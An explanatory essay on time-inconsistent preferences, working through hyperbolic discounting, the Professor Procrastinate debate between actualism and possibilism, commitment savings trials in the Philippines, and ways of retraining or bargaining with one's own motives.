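Suppose someone can have 50 units of enjoyment on day 5 or 100 on day 8, but not both.

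| Seen from | 50 on day 5 | 100 on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 ÷ 6 = 8.3 | 100 ÷ 9 = 11.1 |
| Day 3 | 50 ÷ 3 = 16.7 | 100 ÷ 6 = 16.7 |
| Day 4 | 50 ÷ 2 = 25 | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 |
| Day 5 | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100. By day 3 she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the 50, though she has learned nothing new about either reward. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies poverty, uses the term "present bias" for this pattern, in which people expect to be more patient than they turn out to be.

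Economists usually assume a different curve, in which each day of delay multiplies the value by the same number. If that number is 0.9, the rewards are worth 29.5 and 43.0 on day 0, and 50 and 72.9 on day 5. The larger reward stays ahead by the same proportion, so the preference never reverses. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will treat money this way. If the 50 and 100 were dollars, she could borrow against the 100 on day 5 and have almost all of it immediately. The problem therefore mainly concerns things like sleep, food and leisure, and people who can't borrow cheaply.

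Ainslie reports that experimenters have found such reversals in people and other animals since the 1970s. Everyday complaints about poor willpower suggest that knowing about the reversals doesn't remove them. In one experiment, participants chose between amounts of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds. Their valuations fell hyperbolically with delay, although they received all their winnings at the end of the session. They seem to have valued the announcement of a win for its own sake, like points in a game. So the formula can fit people's choices well without showing what they are impatient for.

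### Are such preferences irrational?

Miller and Yampolskiy, writing about artificial agents, argue that preferences that change over time need not be irrational. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it does what it most prefers. On day 0 the woman ranks all her options consistently and picks the best, and on day 5 she does so again with a different ranking. Two people aren't irrational just because they disagree, and Miller and Yampolskiy think the same is true of a person and her later self. Rationality also doesn't require the economists' usual discount curve. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

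One objection is that she is open to a money pump. Suppose she holds a ticket for the 50. On day 0 she pays a small fee to exchange it for a ticket for the 100, and on day 5 she pays another to change it back, so she ends up with her original ticket and has lost two fees. But if she foresees the second exchange, she will refuse to pay for the first. And a couple with a joint account could lose money in the same way if one controlled it on Mondays and the other on Fridays, without either being irrational.

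The comparison with a couple is sound, but it shows only that she has a utility function on each day. Ainslie suggests a stricter test, whether she would prefer the option from a distance. A hundred days before day 0, the rewards are worth 0.47 and 0.92, almost the same ratio as their amounts. The test makes sense if only closeness changed her mind. But people also learn things when the moment arrives. Someone who plans weeks ahead to skip lunch on a long hike may find that she underestimated her hunger, in which case her earlier view deserves less trust.

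Even if neither ranking is irrational, on day 0 she can't be content with the coming reversal, because she wants the 100 and expects not to get it. Economists call a person naive if she doesn't foresee her change of mind and sophisticated if she does. A naive person plays video games today and intends to clean her room tomorrow, then does the same the next day. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today.

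### Professor Procrastinate

The sophisticated person treats her future laziness as a fact to plan around. Philosophers disagree about whether she should. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith published in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used it in 1986 to defend this kind of planning. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate job. If the professor accepts but never writes the review, the student will get no job.

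| What she does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 4 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

Let p be the chance that she would write the review if she accepted. Accepting is worth 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p, so it is better than declining only if p is above 0.4. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a broken promise would ruin the student's career and so had a value of −50 instead of 0, p would have to be above 54 ÷ 60 = 0.9. If nobody else could read the paper and declining were worth only 1, p would only have to be above 0.1.

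Cohen and Timmerman argue in *Probabilism* that such calculations settle what someone ought to do. They hold that free choices leave the future open, so there is not yet any fact about whether she would write the review, only a probability. We can use the calculation without accepting their theory of free will, because if there is a fact but she doesn't know it, she still has to decide based on how likely she thinks she is to write the review.

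### Actualism and possibilism

The dispute is sharpest when she could write the review but certainly wouldn't. Actualists say that she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists say that she should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that both sides can agree about what she is able to do. Writing the review is in her feasible set in the sense that she would succeed if she tried. The two sides disagree about whether the fact that she won't try affects what she ought to do now.

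Possibilists object that actualism excuses vice. A diligent colleague with the same free afternoon would have a duty to accept, but the professor escapes that duty just by being unreliable. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism seems to imply that he should kill one today.

But possibilism can require acts that lead to disaster. It implies that the professor should accept even if she is certain not to follow through and the student would be ruined by relying on her. It also has odd implications for a person's own interests. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who would benefit from a trip but is so nervous about flying that, if she bought a ticket, she wouldn't board the plane. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket. Possibilists answer that she ought to buy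 it and board, but that she ought not to buy it given that she won't board, which is the advice she can use.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, which would be as good as anything he can do. But he will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, whom he finds tedious. Under possibilism, what Andy would do is irrelevant, so he is allowed to play games and strengthen his selfishness, whereas under actualism he should read Singer.

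Jackson and Pargetter try to keep something from both views by saying that the professor ought to accept and write the review, and also that she ought not to accept. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The two claims are consistent because the first is based on comparing whole plans, and the second on comparing first steps, given what would follow them.

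For planning, it is more useful to ask whether she can settle the matter now. If she would fail to write the review only because she would accept without intending to write it, she can change that today by accepting sincerely, so her insincerity is no reason to decline. But if she will procrastinate next week whatever she resolves today, she should plan for that much as she would plan for an unreliable colleague's behaviour. Philosophers call such views securitist because they restrict a person's options to what she can secure by her present intentions and attitudes.

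Timmerman and Cohen answer the complaint about vice in *Moral Obligations* by distinguishing two senses of "ought". In the first, what a person ought to do now depends on her shortcomings, even if, as Timmerman puts it elsewhere, this means doing something wrong to prevent herself from doing something worse. In the second, she ought to do the best she could. The professor can therefore be right to decline and still deserve criticism for being so unreliable that she has to decline.

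She should also consider whether she can raise the chance. Suppose it is 0.3, so accepting is worth 3. If she arranged to go through the paper with the student on Thursday, the chance might rise to 0.7. If going through the paper has a value of −1 for her, accepting would then be worth 7 − 1 = 6, which is better than declining. Ainslie argues that people predict their own self-control partly from their past behaviour, and that expecting to fail makes them more likely to give up. If she declines every request, she will never have evidence that she can keep a promise.

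### Tying one's own hands

The meeting on Thursday is a mild commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder or more expensive for someone to act on a later change of mind. Such devices suit a person who is confident of her values and can foresee when the temptation will come, but she must act in time. The woman choosing between 50 on day 5 and 100 on day 8 would give up as much as 11.1 − 8.3 = 2.8 on day 0 to make sure she waits, but only about 1.8 on day 2. From day 3 she would give up nothing, because she no longer prefers to wait.

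The penalty also has to be large enough. On day 5 she values the 50 at 50 and the 100 at only 25, so an immediate penalty must be above 25 to make her wait. If the penalty is 30, taking the 50 would leave her with 20, so she waits. If it is 10, she takes the 50 and ends up with 40, which is worse than having no penalty. A penalty due three days later would have to be above 100, because she divides it by 4.

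*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known field trial of a commitment device, run with a bank in the Philippines. The bank's new account stopped clients from withdrawing money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Count on Commitment*). The researchers first surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients. They then randomly assigned half to the commitment account, a quarter to a marketing campaign without it and a quarter to a comparison group (*Count on Commitment*). A month after the survey, the bank offered the account to 710 people, and 202 (28.4%) opened one.

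Ashraf and colleagues report that after twelve months, the average balance of the group assigned to the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than the comparison group's. If the comparison group's balances had grown by 10%, for example, the assigned group's would have grown by 91%. This average includes people who turned the account down. Only about half of those who opened one had deposited money in it by the end of the twelve months, so a minority of clients must have produced most of the effect. Higher balances at one bank also don't show by themselves that people saved more overall.

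The survey gives some evidence that the account attracted people with the problem it addresses. In answers to hypothetical questions about waiting for rewards, some women were more patient about future choices than about present ones, and these women were significantly more likely to open the account. People with such preferences would be expected to want protection from their own later impatience.

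That account only restricted withdrawals. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports another Philippine trial, of an account that also required regular deposits. The researchers offered it to a random subset of 913 people from a low-income population. In a blog post under the name Hofmann, John explains that clients chose a savings goal, a weekly instalment and their own penalty. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty.

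On average, people who were offered the account saved much more at the bank. But 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. John suggests that their penalties may have been too low to overcome the temptation to skip a deposit, like the penalty of 10 in the example. People who seemed more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to open the account, chose higher penalties when they did, and defaulted less. This fits the idea that people who only partly understand their problem choose commitments that are too weak. Some of those who defaulted may have fallen ill or lost work, and a higher penalty would have hurt them more.

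The two trials differ in their terms and their participants, so we can't tell from them exactly which feature caused the losses. They do show that an average gain can hide harm to many users. Before accepting a penalty, a person should ask how often she has kept similar plans and what she would lose if she failed this time. She should also prefer a device that lets her out in an emergency but not when she just feels lazy.

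### Retraining the motivation

Someone who faces the same temptation every day may do better to change what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the people who resist temptation best may be those whose habits keep it from arising. They seldom struggle, because they turn their attention elsewhere before a conflicting desire gets strong. The man on the sofa could go shopping with a neighbour every Thursday until it became a habit.

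Andy's evening with Peter Singer is also retraining, since it changes what he will want to do tomorrow. An artificial agent might change its future wants more directly. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that rewrites its utility function so that it keeps discounting as it did on the day of the change. If the woman could make this change on day 0, she would still divide the 50 by 6 and the 100 by 9 on day 5, and so would still prefer to wait for the 100.

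People can't edit themselves like that, and some motives barely respond to training. Ainslie notes that training people to associate a drug's cues with something else doesn't stop addictive appetites from arising. Retraining can also remove something worth keeping. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who is drawn to very charitable people but dislikes coming second to strangers. To be happily married to a very charitable person, they would have to stop minding neglect by someone they love, and they might reasonably refuse to change that much.

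### Revising the stated value

Sometimes the motive is right and the stated value is wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. He bases this judgement on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his own friendship with Jim. Nomy Arpaly describes a student who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. The student dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness, although they are good evidence that the work doesn't suit her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do.

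Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still faulty, because she ignored her own conclusion. They can be right even if quitting was the better choice. It would have been better still to recognize her feelings as evidence against the conclusion and revise it before quitting.

If acting against one's judgement is always irrational, a person can avoid counting as irrational by rationalising, which here means changing her judgement at the last minute. Alison McIntyre argues that this is usually worse than giving in while admitting that one shouldn't. Sam at least knows that he ought to stop drinking, so he may do better tomorrow.

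Timing helps tell the two apart. If the woman decides on day 5 that patience is overrated, she should ask whether she would have agreed on day 0, and whether she still agrees on day 9. The chemistry student's doubts would pass this test, because they have grown over months and don't depend on a reward about to arrive.

### Bargaining between values and motives

A person may also find good reasons on both sides. Ainslie thinks that much of what people call willpower is a kind of bargaining between their short-term and long-term interests, in which they treat one choice as a precedent for many. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, someone can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday she values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so she takes the 16. But suppose the same choice will come up next week, and she expects to make the same choice then as now. Taking the smaller reward both times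 is worth 16 + 16 ÷ 8 = 18, and waiting both times is worth 15 + 30 ÷ 9 = 18.3, so she waits.

This requires no outside enforcement, but it depends on her believing that today's choice will decide the later ones. Ainslie says such personal rules last best when they have bright lines that leave little room for exceptions, such as "no drinking on weekdays". But after a lapse, people may conclude that they can't resist chocolate, for instance, and stop trying. Bundling also can't overcome every temptation. With the 50 and the 100, a second choice a week later would add 6.3 to the value of choosing the 50 and 9.1 to the value of choosing the 100. The difference of 2.8 is far too little to close a gap of 25.

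In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, drawing on work with Toby Ord, proposed another model, the moral parliament, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Someone using it imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by their votes would decide the outcome, so even a theory with few delegates has something to trade.

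One could try the same with values and motives. Suppose the man's friend has no food on Monday and would benefit from some extra groceries on Tuesday, when the man's favourite team is on television.

| | By his values | By his motives |
|---|---|---|
| Shops on both days | 14 | 0 |
| Shops on Monday, watches on Tuesday | 10 | 8 |
| Stays on the sofa both days | 0 | 11 |

If each side has half the seats, a lottery between the first and last rows gives his values 7 on average and his motives 5.5. Shopping on Monday and watching on Tuesday is better for both. Bargaining has an advantage over averaging the two columns because it doesn't require a common unit, but the result depends on how the seats are divided. If his values had more than about 71% of the seats, the lottery would give them more than the 10 they get from the compromise, and their delegates would reject it.

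A moral theory's share of the seats depends on how likely the person thinks it is to be true. A wish to stay on the sofa can't be true or false, so nothing comparable determines its share. A bargain with an urge is also hard to enforce, because the urge can't be held to it. If the match were on Monday, the man might watch it and then stay at home on Tuesday as well. He should do the shopping first, or ask a neighbour to come with him.

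Bargaining therefore works best with motives that the agent sees some good in, such as a wish to rest after work. He has no reason to include an urge he sees no value in, like the losing squash player's desire to hit his opponent, in the bargaining unless a small concession is the only way to keep it from controlling what he does.
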